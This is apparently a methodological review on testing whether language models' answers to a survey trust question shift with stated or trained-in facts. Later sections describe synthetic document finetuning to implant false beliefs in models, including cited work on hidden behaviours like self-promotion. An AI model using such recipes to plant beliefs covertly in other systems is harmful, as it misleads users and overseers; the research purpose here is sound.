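Researchers often ask models to answer as people from particular countries. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), two small open models from 2024 simulated ESS respondents in 30 countries on 42 items, including the three trust items. Wang measured how well the simulated country averages correlated with the real ones. When the prompt gave Qwen 2.5-7B only each respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation across items was −0.03. Adding the country name raised it to 0.52, and the country name alone did as well. Richer profiles, with up to 20 attributes, did not consistently improve the correlation.

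The models barely predicted how individuals within a country differed. For Qwen, the correlation between simulated and real individuals was 0.043 on a group of five items, the three trust items and two about social contact. Over all 42 items, the median correlation was 0.028, while a simple regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21.

A correlation of 0.52 could come from knowledge of survey results or from stereotypes about countries, and Wang's experiments can't distinguish the two. The errors suggest that any such knowledge was rough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated country averages were typically off by 0.18. Estimates made by averaging a country's neighbours, without a language model, were off by 0.056 and were closer on 41 of the 42 items. Larger models may do better.

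They may also do better because the WVS has published its questions and results for decades, and models have probably memorised them, as Wightman and colleagues warn. Suppose a model recalls that 5% of Peruvians said most people can be trusted, and the prompt then says that strangers in Peru return nine in ten lost wallets. If the question is how Peruvians answered the survey, the model has good reason to keep the remembered figure, because the new fact has no bearing on a survey that is already over. But its answer would look insensitive to that fact.

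In Wang's study, when the prompt gave only a range of digits, Qwen ranked countries backwards on 10 of the 13 items whose numbers ran against the direction of the question. Naming the two ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem. The codes of the WVS trust items, Q57 to Q63, also run in reverse, so a prompt should always print the answer labels with them.

Models' answers also depend on how the prompt mentions the country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models. The user either mentioned being from a country, asked the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers were 0.34 away from those of the country's population. Mentioning the user's country brought them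 0.007 closer, asking the model to answer as if it came from there 0.031, and asking for a prediction 0.073. Prediction also reduced the distance most for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, while the three versions had about the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even the user's remark changed the answers noticeably, though often not towards the answers of people in that country. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.14 when only the prompt's language changed. Some of that movement is chance, because the researchers took only one answer per question in each condition. A fact test should still mention the same country, or none, in every condition.

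GPT-5.4 predicted trust poorly. It greatly overstated how far India was above the world average and failed to predict China's high trust. But the trust measure combines Q57 with 12 questions about confidence in institutions, so the errors may have little to do with trust in other people.

A company's home country seems to be a poor predictor of its model's values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), ten Chinese and ten American models used WVS items to rate how justifiable 19 actions are, from divorce to terrorism. Both groups' answers were more similar to those of American respondents than to those of Chinese respondents. The difference in similarity averaged about 0.30 and was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Prompting in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona moved the answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese respondents.

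These results don't support conclusions about trust. None of the 19 items concerns it, and Haslett and colleagues standardised the ratings within each respondent and model. Their comparison therefore shows which actions are rated more justifiable than others, but not whether a respondent or model gives high or low ratings overall, which is what matters for Q57.

### Whether models track changes in national attitudes

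A country's attitudes change, so a model's otherwise good description of them can be out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested this with four models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked the models what share of adults in a country would choose each answer to a set of WVS questions, sometimes naming a year between 1999 and 2023, and averaged ten replies. They combined the answers into a position on a two-dimensional map of cultural values and compared it with the real population's position for 40 countries, each with at least three surveys.

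Trust in other people is one of the map's 13 components. Across countries, the models' average code on this item was 1.70, very close to the survey's 1.72. These averages correspond to about 30% trusting answers from the models and 28% in the survey. However, an average across countries can be accurate even if the models overstate trust in some countries and understate it in others.

Naming the country brought the models' map positions much closer to those of the real populations, reducing the distance from 0.49 to 0.62 units down to 0.15 to 0.24. For scale, the average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre. The models mostly kept countries as far apart as they really are, whereas Qwen 2.5-7B in Wang's study placed them too close together. The two studies used different models and asked the questions differently, and either difference could explain the contrast.

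The models were worse at reproducing change over time. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they reproduced only part of the movement, and the median share ranged from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. Six other countries had reversed course. Across the four models and these six countries, the models reproduced a sharp turn of reasonable size at the right time in only four of 24 cases.

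A model could get the general direction right just by giving more secular and tolerant answers for later years. To test for this, the researchers compared each step in a model's path with the country's actual change over the same years, then shuffled the steps among the periods. If the model's answers reflect when change occurred, the match should get worse after shuffling. It did so clearly for Gemini and only just for Claude. For GPT-5.5, the difference was significant only in the 14 countries with four surveys, where the test has more power. Qwen showed no sign of a difference.

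The study also reports that when the prompt gave no year, the models' answers best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. This lag is weaker evidence than it looks because it can't be negative, so random errors in placing a country would produce an average lag even in a fully up-to-date model. Random errors would also make stable countries appear to move, as the four in the study did. The shortfall in steadily changing countries is more convincing, since random errors would tend to lengthen the models' paths, not shorten them.

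The study does not report a separate trend for trust, so these results do not show whether models track changes in it. One could check by asking a model for the share of trusting answers to Q57 in each survey year. If the real share rose from 20% to 30% and the model's estimate rose from 24% to 28%, the model would have captured 40% of the change.

Daryani and colleagues point out that naming a year may not bring out all the information a model holds about the past. A year is an indirect cue because the model has to recall what changed and work out how that affected people's answers. If the prompt states the change, such as a rise in the number of lost wallets returned, the model doesn't have to recall it.

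## What it means for an answer to be sensitive to a changed fact

When a prompt states the relevant fact, a researcher can write two versions of the prompt and compare the answers. One version might state that strangers returned 80 of 100 lost wallets and the other that they returned 30, with every other word the same. Fact sensitivity (FS) is the difference in expected score between the two:

FS = E[*Y* | *x*, *f*₁] − E[*Y* | *x*, *f*₀].

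Here *Y* is the score of one answer, which on Q57 is 1 if trusting and 0 if not. The version of the fact that favours trust is *f*₁, the other version is *f*₀, and *x* is everything else in the prompt. If a model gives trusting answers 55% of the time after the higher figure and 35% after the lower one, FS = 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. The formula also works when a researcher trains two copies of a model on documents that state different versions of the fact, then asks both the same question.

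Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, use nearly the same measure for moral dilemmas. They changed one aspect of each dilemma, for example by replacing anonymous hostages with "your family", and measured how much more often a model chose to break a moral rule. They estimated each probability from 60 answers, spread over three question forms and both orders of the options. Most of the 22 models shifted by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others on average across the dilemmas, but a lopsided baseline still limits the possible shift on a single question.

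Sauter and Schirmer also report a flip rate, which measures how often the more probable choice changes. A move from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a flip, but a much larger move from 0.10 to 0.45 does not. On a single item such as Q57, the difference in scores is much more informative than the flip rate.

### Size, direction, proportion and selectivity

FS measures both the size and direction of the shift, with a negative value meaning the answer moved the wrong way. Judging whether a response is sensible requires more than one pair of facts. A sensible response is proportionate, meaning it is larger when the evidence is stronger, so 8,000 of 10,000 wallets should move an answer at least as much as 8 of 10. It is also selective, meaning it occurs only when the fact is relevant. The number of lost wallets that were brown has no bearing on trust, so changing it from 80 to 30 of 100 should move the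 answer by no more than the noise floor.

Sauter and Schirmer did not test selectivity, and they acknowledge that they had no control for morally irrelevant changes. All of their variations gave reasons for breaking the rule, so some of the shift could come from adding any vivid detail. Using some facts that favor breaking the rule and others that favor following it would help rule this out.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested all four properties in biology. Models read up to 16 experimental results one at a time. After each, they stated the probability that a hypothesis was true, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene. The weight of the *k*-th result is the change it causes in the log-odds:

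*w*ₖ = logit(*p*ₖ) − logit(*p*ₖ₋₁), where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Comparing odds has an advantage over taking a plain difference in probabilities near the ends of the scale. Moving from 0.50 to 0.80 and moving from 0.90 to 0.973 both multiply the odds by four, although the first shift is 30 percentage points and the second is about 7.

On average, the models raised their estimates after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them very little after inconclusive ones. Igoe and colleagues compared these updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, and found that the updates were generally too large. They summarised the comparison as a slope, where 1 means that updates are the right size on average and 0.5 means that they should be half as large. The models also gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism,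 and most gave too much to broad summaries that were only indirectly related to the hypothesis.

This method compares stated probabilities with real outcomes, so it needs an answer key, which Q57 doesn't have. A researcher who observes a 20-point shift therefore needs another standard to judge whether it is too small, too large or about right.

### A Bayesian standard

Bayes' theorem provides such a standard for someone estimating the share of people who behave honestly. Suppose her initial estimate follows a Beta(6,4) distribution. Its mean is 6/10 = 0.60, and it carries as much weight as having already observed six honest people and four dishonest ones. If she treats each lost wallet as one more independent observation, then after learning that people returned *k* of *n* wallets, her estimate becomes

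(6 + *k*)/(10 + *n*).

This gives 86/110 ≈ 0.78 for 80 of 100 wallets and 36/110 ≈ 0.33 for 30 of 100. Her estimate should therefore differ by about 0.45 between the two versions of the fact.

The formula also shows how large a proportionate response is. With ten wallets, 8 returned gives 0.70 and 3 returned gives 0.45, a difference of 0.25. With 1,000 wallets at the same return rates, the difference is 0.50. Most of that increase comes from going from 10 wallets to 100, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds little.

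How far the estimate should move also depends on how much evidence was already behind it. Someone with a Beta(60,40) prior also starts at 0.60, but her prior is equivalent to 100 earlier observations. The same 100 wallets take her to 0.70 or 0.45, a difference of only 0.25. Both people are reasoning correctly, and nobody could tell from their initial estimates which of them should move more.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a way to measure this hidden quantity in language models. They gave models evidence about a coin, added *m* new tosses and asked for a new estimate of how often it lands heads. They then fitted the equation

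estimate = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ,

where π is the share of heads in the original evidence and κ the share in the new tosses. The weight of the original evidence, expressed as a number of new tosses, is *w* = *m* × *a*/*S*. For an ideal reasoner who starts with no view about the coin, sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so *w* = 16 × 64/16 = 64, as it should be.

Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed every toss, and of 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was 58 to 67 in both formats. This is another reason to let the model reason in a fact test. Researchers who vary the strength of the evidence should also keep its format the same, because switching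 from a list to a total can change the response as much as adding dozens of observations.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a more favourable result for larger models, which updated their probabilities for various propositions more consistently with the theorem. Both results can be true because a model can get better at judging which of two claims some evidence supports without getting better at judging how much weight to give 64 observations. Together, they are a reason not to assume that a capable model will meet the numerical standard in the wallet example.

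### From an estimate to an answer

The answer to Q57 isn't a percentage, so someone who has worked out that 78% of people behave honestly still has to decide whether this means that "most people can be trusted". There are several reasonable ways to decide.

She might take "most" to mean more than half, or she might consider the stakes. If she gains *G* by relying on an honest person and loses *L* by relying on a dishonest one, trusting benefits her on average only when the honest share exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). With the gain of 1 and loss of 10 from the earlier example, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model might also give trusting answers in proportion to its estimate. Someone who regards trust as a moral stance may not use the estimate at all.

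| How the estimate becomes an answer | Trusting answers after 80 of 100 | Trusting answers after 30 of 100 | FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most" means more than half | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trust only if the honest share exceeds 0.91 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answer in proportion to the estimate | 78% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Treat trust as a moral stance | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |

The first three rows use the same estimates, 0.78 and 0.33, but their results range from no sensitivity to the maximum. An FS of zero on Q57 therefore doesn't mean that a model ignored the fact, and an FS of 1.00 doesn't mean that it reasoned better than a model with 0.45.

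A test can also miss sensitivity if it only compares a prompt containing an encouraging fact with a prompt containing no fact. Someone who takes "most" to mean more than half and starts with an estimate of 0.60 already gives the trusting answer. Learning that people returned 80 wallets wouldn't change her answer, but learning that they returned 30 would reverse it.

The forecast question suggested earlier, about how many of ten lost wallets strangers would return, avoids most of these difficulties. The example implies answers of about 7.8 and 3.3, which the researcher can compare directly with the model's. If the forecast moves by four or five wallets and Q57 doesn't move, the model has used the fact but not as a reason to change its answer on trust. The wording of the forecast question should stay fixed, because wording can affect how much weight a model gives a stated fact. Li and colleagues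 told models the probability of heads and found that this figure could count as much as 54 observations under one question, while under another no amount of new evidence moved the answer, even though both questions had the same correct answer.

### What lost wallets show about trust

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant took each wallet to the front desk of a bank, museum, post office, hotel or public office, said it had been found on the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and three business cards bearing the supposed owner's email address. Some held no money and others the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

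People reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also put $94.15 in some wallets. The reporting rate there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller amount and 72% with the larger one. More than 98% of the cash was still in the returned wallets that were audited.

Most people don't expect lost wallets to be returned more often when they contain more money. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average predictions fell from 73% for empty wallets to 65% and then 55% as the amount increased. A group of 279 leading academic economists did somewhat better, with average predictions of 69%, 69% and 66%. Only 18% of the first group and 29% of the economists correctly predicted an increase. A prompt about lost wallets should therefore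 state how much money was in them, since readers may otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

The experiments also indicate which figures are believable. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries. A claim that strangers return 30 of 100 wallets is well within that range, 80 is slightly above it, and the nine in ten used earlier in this reference is further above it. A model trained on text about the study may treat that last figure as implausible.

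In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues compared wallet reporting rates with answers to the WVS trust question and its counterparts in two other surveys. Across countries, the correlation was 0.58. In the 30 countries with repeated measurements, correcting for measurement error raised it to 0.69. This is high for two such different measures, and it makes the wallet rate one of the better supporting facts for Q57. But the rate was not reliably related to another survey's trust item, which asks whether people assume that others "have only the best intentions".

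The people who received the wallets were front-desk staff in large cities, not a sample of the population. This is less of a concern for comparing countries, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found similar results when they restricted the survey data to employed people in such cities. It remains a concern for using the wallet results to judge strangers in general, because a receptionist at work may behave differently from a passer-by at night. One way to allow for this is to count each wallet as only part of an observation. If the person in the Bayesian example gives each of the 100 wallets a tenth of the full weight, her estimates become 0.70 and 0.45 instead of 0.78 and 0.33, and the difference shrinks from 0.45 to 0.25.

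Countries with higher wallet-reporting rates tend to have more trusting populations, but this correlation doesn't show how much one person, or one model, should change an answer after reading about the wallets. It therefore doesn't give a target for FS either.

### How far the answer should move

Suppose a model's forecast rises by one wallet in ten when the Bayesian example calls for four or five. A critic could call this dogmatism, since the model barely used a relevant fact, but a defender would reply that a careful reader would not take a single unsourced sentence at face value.

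On the defender's argument, if the person in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that the report is worthless, her estimate should be halfway between her initial 0.60 and the full update. That gives 0.69 for the report of 80 wallets and 0.46 for the report of 30, a difference of 0.23. She may also have reason to distrust the report of 30 more, because under her prior a result of 80 in 100 is almost three times as likely as a result of 30, so the lower figure is more likely to be an error. Unequal responses to good and bad news are therefore not necessarily a sign of bias.

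But there is a limit to how much doubts about the source can justify. In this example, a difference of one wallet in ten would be appropriate only if she thought the report had about a 78% chance of being worthless. That much doubt is reasonable for an anonymous claim but hard to defend for a detailed description of a large experiment.

High sensitivity is just as ambiguous, because a model whose answer moves by the full 0.45 may be reasoning well or may be going along with whatever the prompt contains. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments moved models' answers towards the arguments' viewpoint. This happened both when the arguments appeared as a block of text and when the prompt told the model that it had already agreed with each one. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) describe persuasion as a risk because it can lead models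 to adopt false beliefs. But a one-sided argument can contain good reasons, so a shift towards it is not necessarily a mistake.

Human reactions can't settle what counts as sensitivity to a changed fact either, because people are not always persuaded by good arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether a reply would change the original poster's view. Every model's judgments agreed only slightly with whether real people had changed their views. The study tested how well models judge persuasion, not how their own answers change.

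Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the quality and relevance of the evidence. A model that discounts an unsourced sentence should change its answer more when the prompt describes a large, well-conducted study. If its answer still doesn't change, dogmatism becomes more likely, provided that the model has understood the fact and considers it relevant to the question. A model that reasons well should respond less to an unreliable source than to a reliable one, and not at all to an irrelevant fact such as the number of brown wallets. A model that responds equally to all three is pliable, even if its FS on the main fact is close to the Bayesian figure. In the extreme case, a pliable model changes its answer because the user holds an opinion, without any new evidence.

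Sauter and Schirmer say it is an open normative question how sensitive moral judgments should be. They describe one view that a model should apply rules consistently, and another that it should weigh circumstances much as people do, which raises the question of which people to imitate. There is less room for dispute over a forecast about wallets, because probability theory limits which responses are reasonable once the prior and the reliability of the source are known. Q57 falls somewhere between a moral judgment and a forecast. It is reasonable to require that the forecast change in proportion to the evidence, and that the answer to Q57, if it changes, change in the same direction.

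### Facts and attitudes in people

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) notes that fact-checks reliably influence beliefs but have negligible effects on attitudes, and tests whether this is because the corrected beliefs matter little to the people who hold them. In two large online samples, participants described an attitude they held deeply and the belief most central to it (the "focal" belief). Each participant then read one of three texts, assigned at random: a factual counterargument to their focal belief, written by a language model; a similar counterargument to a "distal" belief, which was relevant to the attitude but which they hadn't mentioned; or a placebo.

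The counterarguments weakened both kinds of belief, and the effects were still present a week later. Yet attitudes changed more, and more durably, when the argument targeted the focal belief. Participants in the distal group had taken in the information, so a failure to learn doesn't explain why their attitudes changed less. Similarly, a model could accept the wallet figure but change its answer to Q57 only slightly, because that answer depends mainly on something else, such as the risk of fraud.

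Argyle and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from tailoring. AI-written messages changed people's political attitudes, but messages customised to the recipient's traits and beliefs were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. Customising may add little because a generic message already addresses what most recipients care about. An argument against a distal belief, by contrast, is designed to avoid what the person has described as central.

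Changing one attitude also doesn't necessarily change related ones. In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) found this even among people whose opinions normally go together. If a fact raises a model's trust in strangers (Q61) but doesn't change its answer to Q57, the model is inconsistent by a strict standard, but people show the same pattern.

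Small changes in attitude don't mean that people are generally closed to evidence. They are more often a sign that a fact matters little to them than that they reject it. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research doesn't support the claim that partisans inevitably reason in a biased way. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu challenged people on the political issues they cared about most, and participants became more extreme only when the arguments were vitriolic.

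Li, Pasek and Krosnick (2025), in *A certainty-weighted, belief-based model of political attitudes*, model attitudes towards the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, as a combination of beliefs weighted by certainty. A simplified version shows how small the effect of one fact can be. Suppose someone's trust is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and beliefs about honesty with lost property make up a tenth of it. If her estimate of that honesty changes by the full 0.45, her trust changes by only 0.045. This response is proportionate, but it is below the noise floor of 0.07 in the earlier worked example. To detect it, a researcher would need more samples and wordings, or a fact that matters more to the answer. Asking the model beforehand what its answer to Q57 depends on may suggest such a fact, although the reasons it gives may not be what determines its answer.

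## Changing the facts and checking that the model took them in

After finding a fact that should affect the answer, a researcher has to write two versions of it and make sure the model takes in each one. The survey score alone won't show whether either step failed. If the versions are badly matched, some other difference between them can change the answer. If the model ignores or rejects the fact, the answer stays the same.

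### Writing a matched pair

The two versions should match in length, source, tone and amount of detail, but one should give evidence that people can be trusted and the other evidence that they can't. Neither should contain the survey answer or a paraphrase of it, such as "strangers deserve our trust", because a model can repeat such a sentence without drawing any conclusion from the evidence. Poll results like "most residents say that others can be trusted" should be left out for the same reason.

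A full pair for Q57 could begin with this encouraging version:

> In May 2026, researchers from a public university left 100 wallets on pavements in ten cities. Each wallet held the equivalent of $15 in cash, a key and a card with the owner's email address. Within 30 days, strangers had returned 75 wallets with the cash still inside. The owners of the other 25 wallets heard nothing.

The discouraging version swaps two numbers:

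> In May 2026, researchers from a public university left 100 wallets on pavements in ten cities. Each wallet held the equivalent of $15 in cash, a key and a card with the owner's email address. Within 30 days, strangers returned 25 wallets with the cash still inside. The owners of the other 75 heard nothing.

The passages use the same words and the same figures, so length, vocabulary and the presence of a high number can't explain a shift in the model's answers. Both return rates fall within the range that Cohn and colleagues found across countries. A reader who starts with the Beta(6,4) prior from the earlier example should forecast about 7.4 returned wallets in ten after reading the first passage and 2.8 after reading the second.

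To test selectivity, the researcher can replace the last two sentences with "Of the wallets, 75 were brown and 25 were black", then swap those numbers too.

The study in these passages is invented, so web search should be off. Otherwise the model may search for the study and find nothing. The date should also fall after the model's training cutoff, so that its training data doesn't cover what really happened that month.

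Longer texts are harder to match, because an article about unreturned wallets will have different incidents and quotations from one about returned wallets. One way to check the match is to blank out the figures and outcomes and ask readers which version they have. If the texts are well matched, readers should do no better than chance.

### Stating the fact in the prompt

The easiest way to give a model a fact is to put the passage above the question. This works with any commercial model, and starting a new conversation without the passage undoes the change. A researcher can also try ten return rates or five different sources in an afternoon.

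The drawback is that the model may treat the passage as fiction or as a claim to dispute. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave Qwen3-8B false facts in its system prompt, ranging from plausible invented events to absurdities such as New York being the capital of Canada. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. In a test with 80 facts, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses.

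This criterion is too strict for a survey test. Someone who has just read about the wallets may well mention the report when explaining her answer, and so may a model that treats the report as true. The 30% is more worrying because it means the model usually didn't act on the fact at all. Models should act more often on a believable figure about wallets than on a claim that Canada has a new capital.

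Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that facts supplied in a prompt were also fragile. They had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and used the most effective one. Models then applied the fact in practical tasks and estimates, but often dropped it when told to answer from common sense and first principles, or when another model argued against it. Models told to pretend that the fact was true performed similarly, scoring well on direct questions but poorly under scrutiny.

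Q57 doesn't put the model under that kind of pressure, so stating a fact in the prompt can be enough to test whether the model's answers respond to it. The passage should avoid words like "imagine" and "suppose", which invite the model to answer for a fictional world. If the model reasons before answering, the researcher can also record, for each version of the passage, how often the model accepts it, disputes it or treats it as hypothetical.

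### Training the fact into the model

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) changes the model instead of the prompt. The researcher trains it on thousands of generated documents that treat the fact as true, then asks the survey question with no passage above it. Slocum and colleagues used these steps:

1. Write a "universe context", which describes in several paragraphs a world where the fact is true, including background and consequences.
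2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type. It then writes the documents and revises each of them once.
3. Put the same marker at the start of every document, exclude that marker from the training loss, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures make the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.
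4. Train the model to predict the text of this mixture, usually with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long (20 million tokens in total), plus 40,000 web pages. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the least plausible facts. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports good results at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with about 9,600 longer documents totalling almost the same number of tokens.

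Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact generating the documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Documents for two trained copies, one per version of the fact, would therefore cost about $160 or $32, before any training. The method is also much less flexible than a prompt, because every new return rate requires another corpus and another training run. It also requires a model the researcher can finetune.

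Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More varied documents made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the fact, but made them much better at applying it to related matters. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference. Prompts are therefore a better way than SDF to test whether a model discounts weak sources.

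SDF can also damage a model in ways that affect an attitude score. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured how decisively models choose between pairs of items. They averaged |2*P* − 1|, where *P* is the estimated probability that the model prefers the first item. The average is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if every preference is certain. It fell from 0.65 to 0.33 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.85 to 0.42 for Llama-3.3-70B after SDF on documents about hidden behaviours such as self-promotion.

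Suppose decisiveness on Q57 fell similarly. A model that gives the trusting answer 10% of the time has a decisiveness of |2 × 0.1 − 1| = 0.8. Halving that to 0.4 would raise the trusting share to 30%, whatever the documents said about wallets. Comparing the two trained copies with each other, instead of with the original model, removes any shift they share. But if both copies move towards 50%, a real difference between them also shrinks.

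To reduce the damage, Nutter and colleagues train the added weights on the base model, which has had no chat training, and then add them to the finished chat model. In a test with five false facts on Qwen3-14B, this "grafting" avoided 85% of the loss of decisiveness. The belief score for the false facts was slightly lower, at 82 instead of 93.

Documents can also teach a model more than the fact they were written to teach. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that finetuning GPT-4.1 on 147 examples from right-leaning think tanks moved its answers to the right even on topics far from tax policy, such as the environment. Articles about unreturned wallets could similarly make a model more pessimistic in general. The two corpora should therefore share their outlines, genres and lengths, as they do in *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), a study of descriptions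 of AI users.

### Testing whether the model believes the fact

Researchers generally say a model believes a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true. Slocum and colleagues tested three properties to see how deep this belief goes. They compared prompting and SDF with mechanistic editing, which changes particular associations in the model's weights without training on documents. The table summarises their results and adds an invented example of each test for the wallet fact.

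| Property | Example for the wallet fact | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality: the model applies the fact to related matters | Estimate how many lost phones a city's residents replace each year | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Robustness: the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny | Argue over four turns that the return rate was different | Weak | Weak | Strong |
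| Internal representation: the fact resembles true statements in the model's activations | Apply a truth probe to "Strangers returned 75 of 100 wallets" | Passes a standard probe | Weak | Passes a standard probe; only the most plausible facts pass a stricter one |

The tests covered 24 false facts, and SDF did worst on those that contradicted basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A wallet study dated after the training cutoff should be much easier to implant. Researchers can check this in advance by measuring the probability that the original model assigns to the false answer, which was a good predictor of how well SDF worked (*r*² near 0.6 on most tests).

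The belief rates leave out responses that a judging model labeled ambiguous. If 45 of 100 responses fit the implanted fact, 5 fit the original and 50 are ambiguous, the reported rate is 90%. Anyone using these tests as a manipulation check should report the ambiguous share too.

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. It can supplement behavioural tests but shouldn't replace them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model believes it. Failing the stricter probe doesn't prove disbelief either, because that probe may detect the unusual style of synthetic documents.

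Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the flexibility of prompting with the depth of SDF. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact placed in a tag before it, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of responses showing belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. When the prompt contained a false fact, the original model's activations decoded to words like "false" and "wrong", but the trained model's rarely did.

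This could make it practical to test dozens of return rates on a single model. But the model abandoned these beliefs under push-back more often than beliefs from ordinary SDF, and it still tended to cite the prompt for events after its cutoff. Further training that penalised citing the prompt raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning its source. The belief rate is therefore much less useful as a manipulation check after this training.

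A model can also pass belief tests and still fail to use the fact when it is relevant. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe a model that passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, but whose implanted belief did not steer its later learning as they had hoped. Højmark and Scheurer often found that a model recalled a fact correctly when asked about it but did not mention it in the task they wanted to study. In a trust test, the model might be able to recall the wallet figure but not use it when answering Q57. Researchers may be able to detect this by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions lost property.

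Højmark and Scheurer increased recall by leaving out the marker and the web pages, and by writing documents closer to the test setting. Putting the test prompts in front of the training documents increased recall the most. A trust test should not use this method, because training on Q57 followed by articles about wallets teaches the model the connection that the test is meant to look for.

### Whether the belief spreads

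For an implanted fact to affect Q57, it has to influence other beliefs, such as how honest people generally are. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines this influence in two Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A truth probe estimated the probability each model assigned to the implanted fact, to 20 related statements that the fact should make more likely, and to the negations of those statements. The table shows the average changes in these probabilities after SDF, on a scale from 0 to 1.

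| Implanted fact | Model | Fact itself | Related statements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

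The larger model accepted the cake instructions without changing how it judged related statements. The claim about mathematics clearly changed how both models judged related statements. Some of the smaller changes may be reasonable. For example, one statement related to the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, which hardly follows from the discovery.

Training also narrowed the gap between the probe's readings for plainly true and plainly false statements. In the 8B model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false facts, and to 0.75 after training on ordinary maths problems, so false content was not the only possible cause. This narrowing can move a reading towards the middle without any change of belief. Testing each statement together with its negation helps to distinguish the two, because a real change should raise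 one reading and lower the other, as happened with the claim about mathematics.

For the wallet fact, a researcher could write statements that are less and less closely related to it: first that strangers return lost phones, then that customers point out errors in their favour, and finally that most people are honest. If only the phone answer changes, the model has accepted the fact but applies it narrowly, and there is little reason to expect its answer to Q57 to change.

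### From belief to attitude

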